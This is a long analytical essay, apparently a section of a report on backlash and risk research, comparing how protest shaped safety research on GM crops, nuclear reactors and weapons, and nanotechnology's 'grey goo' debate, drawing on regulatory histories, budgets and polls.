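Some people argued that GM organisms could cause a global catastrophe. In 2001 the soil ecologist Elaine Ingham told a New Zealand inquiry that a modified soil bacterium might have wiped out plant life on land. The bacterium had killed wheat in laboratory soil, but nobody had shown that it could spread through wild soils. In 2014 Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, and several colleagues argued more generally that even a tiny chance of permanently ruining the world's food supply or ecosystems is unacceptable, because a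 society that keeps taking such chances will eventually bring about that ruin. They thought GM crops posed this kind of risk because a few varieties spread across the whole planet and their effects are hard to foresee.

The logic is sound if ruin is possible at all, but critics mostly disputed that premise. Taleb and his colleagues did not identify a way for a modified maize plant to cause irreversible global harm. Most major crops compete poorly in the wild and depend on farmers to plant them, so people could withdraw a dangerous variety much more easily than they could contain a virus. Conventional breeding also spreads unfamiliar combinations of genes around the world.

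A large crop failure is the most believable version of the worry. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize harvest because most of the country's maize shared an inherited trait that made it vulnerable. That trait came from conventional breeding, so the underlying danger is that too many farmers grow similar plants, whether or not those plants are genetically modified.

Crops that make drugs or vaccines pose a more specific hazard because their seeds could get into the food supply. Lheureux and Menrad found that only 16 European trials involved such plants between 1991 and 2001, though they made up 11% of laboratory projects. Contamination of the food supply could poison many people, but probably only in places that received the food.

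GM crops therefore provide very little evidence about whether backlash crowds out research on catastrophic risks. Few experts believed the crops could cause a catastrophe and hardly anyone was studying the possibility, so protest could not take money away from that research. Engineered germs could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but the money for crop research came from food, farming and biotechnology programmes, which were unlikely to have funded work on pandemics or weapons. The case is better evidence that backlash redirects research. When the public objected, officials funded research on the objections, whether or not specialists thought the questions important.

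### What the protesters won

Harrison instead studied whether protest can stop a technology. The study was a summer research project for the Existential Risk Alliance, based on 70 to 80 hours of reading about GM crops and a survey of six historians. Harrison concludes that a small number of protesters achieved a great deal, and found no demonstrations of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s. The protesters had sympathetic Green politicians in several governments and a coalition that included farmers, consumer groups and churches. Campaigners persuaded the British supermarket chain Iceland to drop GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big chains followed within about a year.

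Europe's divided politics also helped activists, who only had to win over a few national governments that could hold up decisions for the whole EU. By 2018, European farmers grew GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The study is less informative about how much of this the protests caused. Mad cow disease and Dolly the sheep were turning people against the industry at the same time, and Harrison regards such "trigger events" as vital. Harrison, who discloses having taken part in AI protests, leaves aside whether stopping GM crops was a good idea and considers fears about AI more credible than fears about GM food. A movement can win a moratorium over a small danger, so its success does not prove that anyone became safer. Harrison's wider comparison of protest movements is more relevant to strategy than to research.

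The laws have remained in place even though public anger has faded. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that they also covered plants made by gene editing, which can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding a gene from another species. The EU loosened the rules for gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026 with a regulation on "new genomic techniques". The regulation entered into force on 16 July but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the European Commission confirms that the old rules cover these plants until then.

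The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* explains that the new law creates two categories of plants. Category 1 plants have changes that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials verify this, the plants are exempt from GM law, including its risk assessment. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and will still need a risk assessment and an authorisation, though regulators may excuse some of them from environmental monitoring after they go on sale.

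Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that, at the European Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1. Europeans fought over these same traits in the 1990s. The exclusion makes some sense given the Farm Scale Evaluations, where the harm to wildlife came from how farmers used the crop and had little to do with how scientists had made it.

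Critics think the lighter category is still too broad. *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026), sent in September, argues that the Commission's technical criteria are not enough to establish that a plant could have arisen naturally or by conventional breeding. The detailed rules, which the Commission plans to adopt in early 2028, will determine what evidence developers must produce before a plant is exempted from the safety tests that followed the protests.

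## How did protest over nuclear technology affect work on meltdowns and nuclear war?

Unlike with GM crops, specialists were already studying the worst outcomes of nuclear power and nuclear weapons before the protests peaked. In a meltdown, a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactive material. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Smaller harms, such as warm water in rivers and radioactive dust in milk, added to American opposition to both technologies. Research on meltdowns grew in the years after the reactor protests began, while public concern about nuclear war nearly vanished once weapons tests moved underground.

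### Warm water

A power station boils water to drive a turbine, then cools the steam with water from a river, lake or bay. In the 1960s this water usually went back 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit (about 6 to 11°C) warmer, which could harm fish and help unpleasant water plants spread. Coal-fired stations caused the same problem, but nuclear stations used heat less efficiently and so released more of it. Manufacturers sold four reactors to American utilities in 1965 and 31 in 1967, and "thermal pollution" became a national controversy.

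The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, replied that the law let it regulate only radiation. The courts agreed, but critics accused the AEC of protecting the power companies. In an official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude that this dispute played a vital part in turning environmentalists against nuclear power. Until then, many had been ready to welcome it as a cleaner alternative to coal.

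A dispute about radiation from the normal operation of nuclear plants followed. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, estimated that the maximum permitted dose would cause 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if every American received it. Most radiation specialists thought this greatly exaggerated the danger, because the limit applied to someone standing at a plant's boundary all year and most plants released less than 3% of what the rules allowed. The AEC still proposed cutting permitted releases about 100-fold.

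By 1971 most nuclear plants planned for inland waterways included cooling towers or ponds, and the argument about warm water died down, but opposition to nuclear power continued. Its critics now distrusted the AEC, and they soon learned of a much more serious problem.

### What the experts already feared

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core quickly or the fuel will melt. Experts expected the containment building, a strong outer shell, to withstand a meltdown in the small early reactors. Manufacturers later made reactors much larger without enlarging the containment buildings in proportion.

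The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, warned that molten fuel from a large reactor might burn through the building's concrete floor. The AEC set up a task force in 1966 at the committee's urging. The task force reported a year later that a meltdown was improbable, but that containment could fail if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

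Since the early 1960s the AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, LOFT ("loss of fluid test"), to study this kind of accident. It kept falling behind schedule, partly because the AEC took money from LOFT and other safety research to develop the fast breeder reactor, which would make more fuel than it used. In this case, enthusiasm for nuclear power clearly crowded out safety research.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the coolant, and about 90% of it ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that emergency cooling would fail, but the Atomic Energy Commission's calculations had not predicted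 the result.

The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, responded by asking the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors, which he had never done before. Some extra research would therefore probably have followed without any protest. But the AEC also tried to keep the test results from the public and from its oversight committee in Congress, and it could not easily have explained why it needed a large programme to solve a problem it was hiding.

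### Calvert Cliffs and the core cooling hearings

The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC interpreted this duty narrowly. It planned to rely on other agencies' assessments, and its licensing boards would discuss environmental questions only if someone raised them.

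Environmental groups sued the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) over Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's interpretation of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had just resigned, and his successor, James Schlesinger, decided not to appeal. In October Schlesinger told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its political battles any more.

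The ruling made the licensing process more useful to critics, although it did not concern meltdowns. The AEC now had to weigh harms such as warm water discharges before it could license a plant, and people who joined a case to protect a bay could also ask about emergency cooling. The Idaho tests had become public knowledge that year. One licensing board decided it knew too little about emergency cooling to approve new applications, and opponents of other plants could then raise the same objection.

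The AEC held a single national hearing on emergency cooling to avoid repeating the argument at every plant. The hearing began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Its transcript filled more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969, had already attacked the AEC's temporary safety rules as vague, and the hearing revealed that some of the AEC's own experts also doubted the rules.

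According to Walker and Wellock, the final rule made only small but important changes. The greater damage was to the AEC's credibility, because front-page stories described government experts disagreeing about whether the main protection against a meltdown would work. The dispute, which began partly over fish, gave outsiders a way to challenge the AEC on its most serious safety problem, but their evidence came from the Idaho tests.

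### A regulator with its own research office

Critics had long complained that one agency should not both promote reactors and judge their safety. The industry was also unhappy, because getting a construction permit took more than 18 months in 1970, up from about a year in 1965. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 made it more urgent to shorten the delays, and Nixon asked Congress for a new agency that could concentrate on licensing and presumably speed it up.

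In 1974 Congress split the AEC in two. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over the promotion of nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. Both opponents of nuclear power and people who wanted more reactors sooner helped bring about an independent regulator.

Congress also established the NRC's research office by statute. Safety researchers no longer had to compete with the breeder reactor for one agency's money. The NRC spent most of its first-year research budget of $52 million on studying accidents and the flow of heat and water, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. Its main concern was the sudden break of a large pipe, the accident at the centre of the 1972 hearing.

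### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

The AEC had never found a good way to estimate how likely a severe accident was. In 1972 it commissioned a study led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. The NRC published the final version in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which it describes as the world's first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment.

Rasmussen's team used diagrams called fault trees. An analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards through the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves, power cuts and human errors that could cause it, then estimates the probability of each event and combines the probabilities. Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when operators need it. A meltdown from this cause should then happen once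 in a million reactor-years.

Multiplying the failure rates of a system and its backup gives the risk of losing both only if the two failures are independent. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a lit candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment. If a single fire can disable both a system and its backup, the true risk may be far higher than the product of their failure rates.

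The study concluded that reactors posed very little risk compared with dangers such as dam failures, air crashes and hurricanes. Some experts, including some at the NRC, objected that it had missed many ways an accident could happen, or that its summary claimed more than the data supported. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape. The instruments did not show this clearly, and the operators did not realise that the core was losing water. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

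The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, many of them frightened by reports that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. Later studies found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

For years the NRC and the industry had concentrated on large pipe breaks, although Rasmussen's team had calculated that small leaks contributed more to the risk. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC paid for studies of how small faults could become serious and expanded research on damaged fuel, hydrogen and the release of radioactive material. It wrote new rules for operator training and control room design. It also set up an office to review information from working plants, because similar malfunctions had happened at other plants and nobody had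 passed on the lesson.

The National Academies call the accident the "principal catalyst" for the shift towards research on severe accidents, so protest deserves less credit for this shift than for the earlier fight over emergency cooling. But when the accident happened, the country already had a regulator with laboratories under contract and a legal duty to study reactor safety. It might not have had such a regulator without the earlier disputes.

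### The money rose, then fell

In April 1990 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert committee that had first warned about molten fuel, wrote to the NRC's chairman about the agency's shrinking research programme. The table uses inflation-adjusted figures from that letter, *NRC Safety Research Program Budget* (1990).

| Fiscal year | Research funding (millions of 1975 dollars) | Whole agency (millions of 1975 dollars) | Research share |
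|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 61.2 | 148.1 | 41% |
| 1981 | 129.5 | 294.6 | 44% |
| 1983 | 110.0 | 277.4 | 40% |
| 1991 (planned) | 36.1 | 218.0 | 17% |

Research funding doubled by 1981, but so did the NRC's whole budget, so research did not become a much higher priority. Over the next ten years, research lost 72% of its funding while the agency as a whole lost 26%. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards blamed this mainly on managers finding it easier to cut contracts with outside laboratories, which received most of the research money, than to dismiss their own staff. *1987 NRC budget*, a report in the trade magazine Nuclear News, describes the same pattern, with most of that year's cut falling on research at the national laboratories.

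Research funding kept falling after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in April 1986, even though 78% of Americans in a poll the next month opposed building more nuclear plants. The backlash may even have contributed to the decline, because a regulator has fewer questions to answer when there are no new plants to license. Utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978. They cancelled at least 120 proposed plants, partly because of public anxiety, according to E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate*.

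For a time the NRC protected research on the worst accidents while its overall research budget shrank. That budget fell from $209 million in 1981 to about $108 million in 1986, before adjusting for inflation. The NRC shut down LOFT, cancelled research on advanced reactors and cut its work on waste and the health effects of radiation. But it spent more on severe accidents and doubled its spending on risk assessment. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which worked mainly on severe accidents, kept receiving about $24 million a year.

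The committee reported further losses by 1990: the laboratories were moving their better people to other work, large-scale test facilities had closed, and most university programmes had essentially ended. It also reported that experiments had confirmed that emergency cooling would cope with the worst credible loss of coolant. This allowed the NRC to relax some requirements, potentially saving the industry about $8 billion. The critics of 1971 had probably been too pessimistic about the cooling systems, but nobody could have known that before the experiments.

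### Why California's law was about waste

The division of power between federal and state governments also affected which harms people complained about. Federal law gives the national government sole control over radiation safety at nuclear plants, so a state legislature that feared a meltdown could not ban reactors for that reason. As Reilly explains in a law journal article, states can still decide whether they need nuclear power and whether it costs too much.

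In 1976 California passed a moratorium on new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Used fuel was piling up at reactors, and a plant that ran out of room for it might have to close, which made plants a risky investment. Waste can also leak, so the buildup supported a safety argument as well as an economic one. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the law, arguing that California's real concern was radiation.

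The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). It accepted that the state's purpose was economic and declined to investigate the legislators' motives. Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, approved of the result but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on when federal law overrides state law.

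The case shows why we should be cautious about inferring people's fears from the laws they pass. A Californian who worried about a meltdown had good legal reasons to talk about storage space and electricity prices instead. The same caution applies to towns that can use planning rules against a data centre but have no power over the AI inside it.

After Three Mile Island, states gained some indirect influence over safety. The NRC began to require plans for evacuating people within ten miles of each plant, and those plans normally needed help from state and local officials. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and its owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Massachusetts also refused to take part in planning for Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided it could evaluate a utility's own plan when officials refused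 to cooperate, and Seabrook later got its licence.

### Fallout and the test ban

The movement against nuclear weapons also grew out of a harm that people could measure near home. American tests in the Pacific in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bones, was turning up in American wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a national scare about this fallout, with scientists warning of leukaemia and genetic damage.

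Protesters linked fallout to the danger of nuclear war, although it was a side issue in the sense that it could make people ill without a war. The largest American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), campaigned against testing, but speakers at its 1960 rally in Madison Square Garden called for an end to the whole arms race.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Americans and Soviets had failed to agree on a complete ban because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would accept only three. It was therefore easier to stop the tests whose fallout contaminated milk than to ban underground tests, which countries could still use to improve their weapons.

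Nuclear testing continued underground after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. According to Boyer, the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. It also developed missiles that could each carry several warheads to separate targets. The physicist Bernard Feld later called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster".

Public attention to nuclear war fell quickly in the 1960s. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem dropped from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. When Gallup asked in 1969 for the two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war. The Student Peace Union, which had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded.

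These figures measure what people thought about first, and they may exaggerate the change in beliefs. Other surveys from 1945 to the mid-1980s found that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed very little. As in the studies of concern about climate change during the pandemic, people could give a threat much less attention without deciding that it was harmless.

### Competing explanations

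The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people suppress their feelings about nuclear war because it is too terrible to think about, a response he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the military and its contractors. Boyer takes both ideas seriously but points out that neither explains the timing, since the bombs and the contractors had been there in the 1950s too. He offers five more specific causes:

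- Treaties and better relations with the Soviet Union made war seem less likely.
- Underground tests and fewer civil defence drills made the weapons less visible.
- Enthusiasm for nuclear power gave the atom a friendlier image.
- Strategy became a specialist subject, and the theory of deterrence suggested that the weapons would prevent their own use.
- The Vietnam War and a new generation of radicals drew activists to other causes.

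The evidence about Vietnam is the most direct. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to Vietnam and related matters, and the board agreed that the war had to come first. In 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Within this one organisation, the war clearly displaced disarmament. But the Student Peace Union had collapsed before the major escalation of the war in February 1965, so Vietnam better explains why concern stayed low than why it first fell.

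The treaty fits the timing of the fall in public worry. It ended most of the fallout, and it also suggested that the superpowers could cooperate, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Some of the relief was reasonable, as Boyer concedes, because the chance of war may have fallen even as the arsenals grew. It is unclear from the polls how many people relaxed because their milk was safe and how many because they trusted the diplomats.

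Boyer's argument about nuclear power is weaker because it rests mostly on optimistic speeches and magazine articles, which do not show that people who liked reactors worried less about bombs. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* suggests a simpler cause that Boyer does not list, which is that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

Research on nuclear war continued after public concern collapsed. Analysts at institutes such as RAND, which worked closely with the Air Force, kept studying deterrence and strategy, often in secret. Staff at the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, worked on later treaties. But much of the outside pressure to choose different questions or to act on the answers disappeared.

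### The return of the disarmament movement

Concern about nuclear weapons revived in the late 1970s. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, wrote a call for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying such weapons. The campaign for this "nuclear freeze" grew into one of the largest peace movements in American history as President Reagan expanded the arsenal.

Peace Magazine gives three reasons for the revival: the end of the Vietnam War, the return of Cold War tension, and radioactive contamination from nuclear power plants, which renewed people's fear of anything nuclear. If the third is right, fear of one nuclear danger spread to another. This is plausible because the connection was easy to see, but the other two causes might have been enough on their own.

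### Why did the two cases turn out differently?

One explanation is that the reactor dispute left behind an agency responsible for the larger danger, meltdowns. The NRC could not license a plant without deciding whether its emergency cooling was good enough, so it needed research on meltdowns even when the public had lost interest. The 1963 treaty dealt with fallout and created no such agency. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency existed, but it could only advise and negotiate, and could not stop a new weapon. An agency's authority over the dangerous technology therefore seems to matter more than whether an agency is assigned to the problem.

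Other differences between the cases could also explain this result. Cooling towers solved the problem of warm water from reactors, much as underground testing solved most of the problem of fallout, but reactors stayed visible to their neighbours, and each new plant brought another hearing. Outsiders could question government experts at those hearings, while military plans were secret. A reactor can also fail without killing anyone, as one did at Three Mile Island, and leave a wrecked core for researchers to study. The Cuban missile crisis, the nearest equivalent for nuclear war, left much less to examine.

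The comparison is also uneven because the evidence on reactors mostly concerns research budgets, while the evidence on weapons mostly concerns public opinion. The sociologist David Meyer points out that an issue's visibility has no necessary relationship to its urgency. Research spending is a limited measure too, because engineers can test a cooling system, but the risk of nuclear war depends largely on the decisions of a few governments, which more research may not change.

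Having a permanent agency still seems to be the best explanation for why meltdown research lasted, and the accident at Three Mile Island probably explains much of its later direction. But the agency's permanence did not guarantee funding for research. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, said at a briefing in May 2001 that research funds had been declining for more than a decade and that he had worried about the agency's ability to do the work it needed (*Official Transcript of Proceedings*).

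In April 2026 the NRC said that its research office would continue to serve the whole agency after a reorganisation, but that the office's programme would be "right-sized" and would favour research useful for critical licensing and oversight. The reorganisation is part of an overhaul of 47 regulations under an executive order from President Trump. McDermott reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that one proposal would abolish a 50-year-old principle of keeping people's exposure to radiation as low as reasonably achievable. In September the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking the NRC to explain how it would keep reactors safe under the new rules.

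## How did fear of a backlash change the questions asked about nanotechnology?

Nanotechnology deals with materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is roughly 80,000 nanometres wide. In the early 2000s, people worried that tiny particles in new materials might damage the lungs of anyone who breathed them in. They also had a very different and much more speculative worry, that tiny machines that copied themselves might consume the living world.

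Few members of the public had an opinion about either danger. But officials and scientists had just watched Europeans turn against GM crops and expected a similar backlash against nanotechnology.

### Machines that copy themselves

The American engineer Eric Drexler made the second danger famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Chemists usually mix substances and rely on molecules bumping into each other at random. Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine about the size of a large molecule that would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Engineers could then build almost any stable structure piece by piece, a process he later called molecular manufacturing.

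One assembler would take far too long to build anything large, so Drexler suggested that assemblers first build more assemblers. In his example, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The number of machines doubles 36 times in ten hours, so one machine becomes about 69 billion. With unlimited raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

The machines would soon run out of material in a bottle of special chemicals. The danger would come from machines that could feed on plants, animals and soil. Drexler warned that such replicators could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. He called the result "grey goo".

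An accident of this kind would require much more than fast copying. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small research group, listed five abilities that one tiny machine would have to combine:

- moving through the environment
- keeping out sunlight and harmful chemicals
- carrying its own blueprints and a computer to read them
- breaking down whatever it found into usable ingredients
- building copies from those ingredients

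Bacteria do something similar, so the combination is not obviously impossible, but an engineer would be unlikely to produce it by mistake.

Hardly anyone studied the scenario. In 2000, 14 years after Drexler's warning, Robert Freitas published *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, which he described as a first attempt at a quantitative analysis. He pointed out that machines taking living matter apart would give off heat. If they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, they would need around 20 months to consume all life. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, organised the writing of safety guidelines for replicators.

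### A prince, a novel and a moratorium

Other people made grey goo much better known. Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, wrote about it in Wired magazine in 2000, and Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* followed in late 2002. Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* grouped the two with a third source of alarm, the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign group that had coined the word "terminator" for sterile GM seeds when it was called RAFI.

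In January 2003 ETC Group announced *The Big Down* (2003), an 80-page report on nanotechnology. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), it called for a halt to all research on molecular manufacturing and a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) points out that only four pages were about molecular manufacturing. The other subjects included the health effects of nanoparticles, jobs and corporate monopolies. But the group had also used the frightening scenario of grey goo to get attention. Early in 2003, its *Green Goo* (2003) described grey goo as a plausible outcome. By July 2004 the group was dismissing it as a red herring.

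Prince Charles, who had been a leading critic of GM food, raised concerns about nanotechnology in late April 2003. British tabloids put grey goo on their front pages, which revived memories of the GM dispute, as ETC Group's *Nanotech Un-gooed!* (2003) describes. The prince had ordered several copies of *The Big Down*, so he had probably also seen its material on health and employment. The next year he wrote that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet.

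Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, said the government was determined to stop nanotechnology from becoming a media scare as big as the one over GM crops. American scientists had the same fear. Vicki Colvin directed a federally funded centre at Rice University that studied nanotechnology and the environment. In April 2003 she warned a congressional committee that public reaction could go from "wow" to "yuck", as it had with GM food. She argued for more research on the risks of nanotechnology.

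In a British poll from January 2004, only 29% of people had heard of nanotechnology, and 19% could offer some definition. Of those who could define it, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse.

### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, also at Rice, had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He was a leading supporter of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the American government's research programme, and he thought Drexler's assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a machine would have to hold many neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, and there would be no room for so many "fingers". He also argued that the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the machine could not release them.

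Drexler replied in open letters. A chemistry magazine published the full exchange on 1 December 2003 as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003). Drexler said his design had no such fingers. It would move whole reactive molecules into position, and living cells already build proteins by adding one molecule at a time.

Smalley answered that the machinery of cells works in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would work without water and guide the molecules mechanically. Smalley thought this ignored the chemistry, because two molecules pushed together will not necessarily react the way an engineer wants. Experiments might have settled much of the dispute, but few scientists had tried to control reactions by guiding molecules mechanically.

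Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of having "scared our children". The New Atlantis (2004), which took Drexler's side, regarded this as an emotional appeal from someone who had stopped trying to win on the science. That is a little unfair to Smalley, whose chemical objections were serious. But his remark suggests he wanted to calm the public as well as correct a technical mistake.

### Which questions did officials ask?

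Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. It also required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used in manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a pattern, as water molecules do when they freeze into ice crystals. Companies already used self-assembly to make some materials.

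The bill that the House passed in May called for a study of molecular manufacturing by name, but the final Act did not. Nanotechnology Now's *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2004) warned that the technology's promise and its dangers might now take society by surprise. Congress still included the worst case in a second study, on responsible development, which had to consider "self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices" and their release into nature. Congress therefore asked what safeguards such machines might need without directly asking whether anyone could build them.

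Drexler himself then tried to remove the risk of grey goo. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which proposed a desktop factory in place of free-roaming assemblers. Its tiny machines would be fixed in place and depend on outside power, instructions and purified chemicals. One factory could still make the parts for another, so production could grow exponentially, but a machine that left the factory would stop working. Somebody would have to design grey goo deliberately, which would be difficult.

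Phoenix and Drexler worried more about people using cheap, fast factories to produce weapons than about runaway machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had drawn attention away from serious issues such as strategic competition. Like the biologists at Asilomar, people discussing nanotechnology had concentrated on a possible accident and said much less about weapons.

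The British government had meanwhile asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. They published their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), on 29 July. The academies found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and put most of their discussion of grey goo in an appendix. They wanted immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, though they called nanoparticles one small area of nanotechnology. They advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous until scientists knew more.

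Corporate Watch (2004), which campaigns against corporate power, alleged that Sainsbury had commissioned the investigation to "park" the controversy. If so, he misjudged the academies, which agreed with the campaigners that nobody knew enough about nanoparticles.

### Money for nanoparticles

Dividing a substance into smaller pieces can make it more hazardous because more of it is exposed. Shrinking round particles from 1,000 nanometres across to 10 gives each gram 100 times as much surface, which is where chemical reactions with the body happen. Very small particles can also travel deep into the lungs.

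Carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin cylinders of carbon, caused particular concern because some are shaped like asbestos fibres. In 2008 a team led by Ken Donaldson at the University of Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long ones caused inflammation and scarring like those caused by long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment identified a shape that manufacturers should avoid, although it could not show how many fibres a worker would breathe in.

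The American government reported that its agencies spent about $35 million on research into the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology in 2005 and about $92 million in 2010. Total federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion, so the share for safety went from roughly 3% to 5%. These figures somewhat overstate spending on safety research. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, checked the 2006 projects and found that about 18% of the money had gone to work that was not mainly about risks.

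British officials adopted the new questions but were slower to fund research on them. The two academies had recommended a new research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years, and the government declined to create it. Its science advisers complained in 2007 that it had spent only about £3 million in five years on studying the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

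Campaigners deserve some credit for the new research. Kevin Ausman, the executive director of the Rice centre, told the Taipei Times (2003) that ETC was the first nonscientific group to address the toxicity of nanomaterials, though he thought some of its other warnings belonged in science fiction. But scientists had started earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* traces federal work on these concerns to the 2003 Act, yet the National Science Foundation had funded the Rice centre since 2001. In May 2004 the reinsurer Swiss Re also warned that unknown toxic effects could make nanotechnology uninsurable. Some of the growth in toxicology would probably have happened without ETC or the prince.

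### Embarrassment or good judgement?

In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) blames embarrassment for the neglect of molecular manufacturing. He writes that researchers who worked on particles and coatings found that the word "nanotechnology" attracted money, but they could not deliver the machines people expected and did not want blame for imaginary swarms of robots. They therefore found it convenient to call the whole idea nonsense. According to Drexler, the founders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative took care to "invite not one speaker, spend not one dime" on molecular manufacturing, and the subject was taboo in the United States for a decade.

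Drexler was describing the rejection of his own life's work, so his account of other people's motives calls for some caution. He also understates his own part in the panic by blaming it on a misreading of his book, which did warn that replicators could destroy the biosphere. But Smalley's complaint about frightened children and Sainsbury's about media scares fit the claim that reputation mattered.

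The other explanation is that funders sensibly chose to study nanoparticles rather than assemblers. Workers were already handling nanoparticles, and toxicologists had the animals, instruments and materials to study their effects, while nobody had an assembler to test. Even Drexler had decided by 2004 that accidental grey goo was not the main danger.

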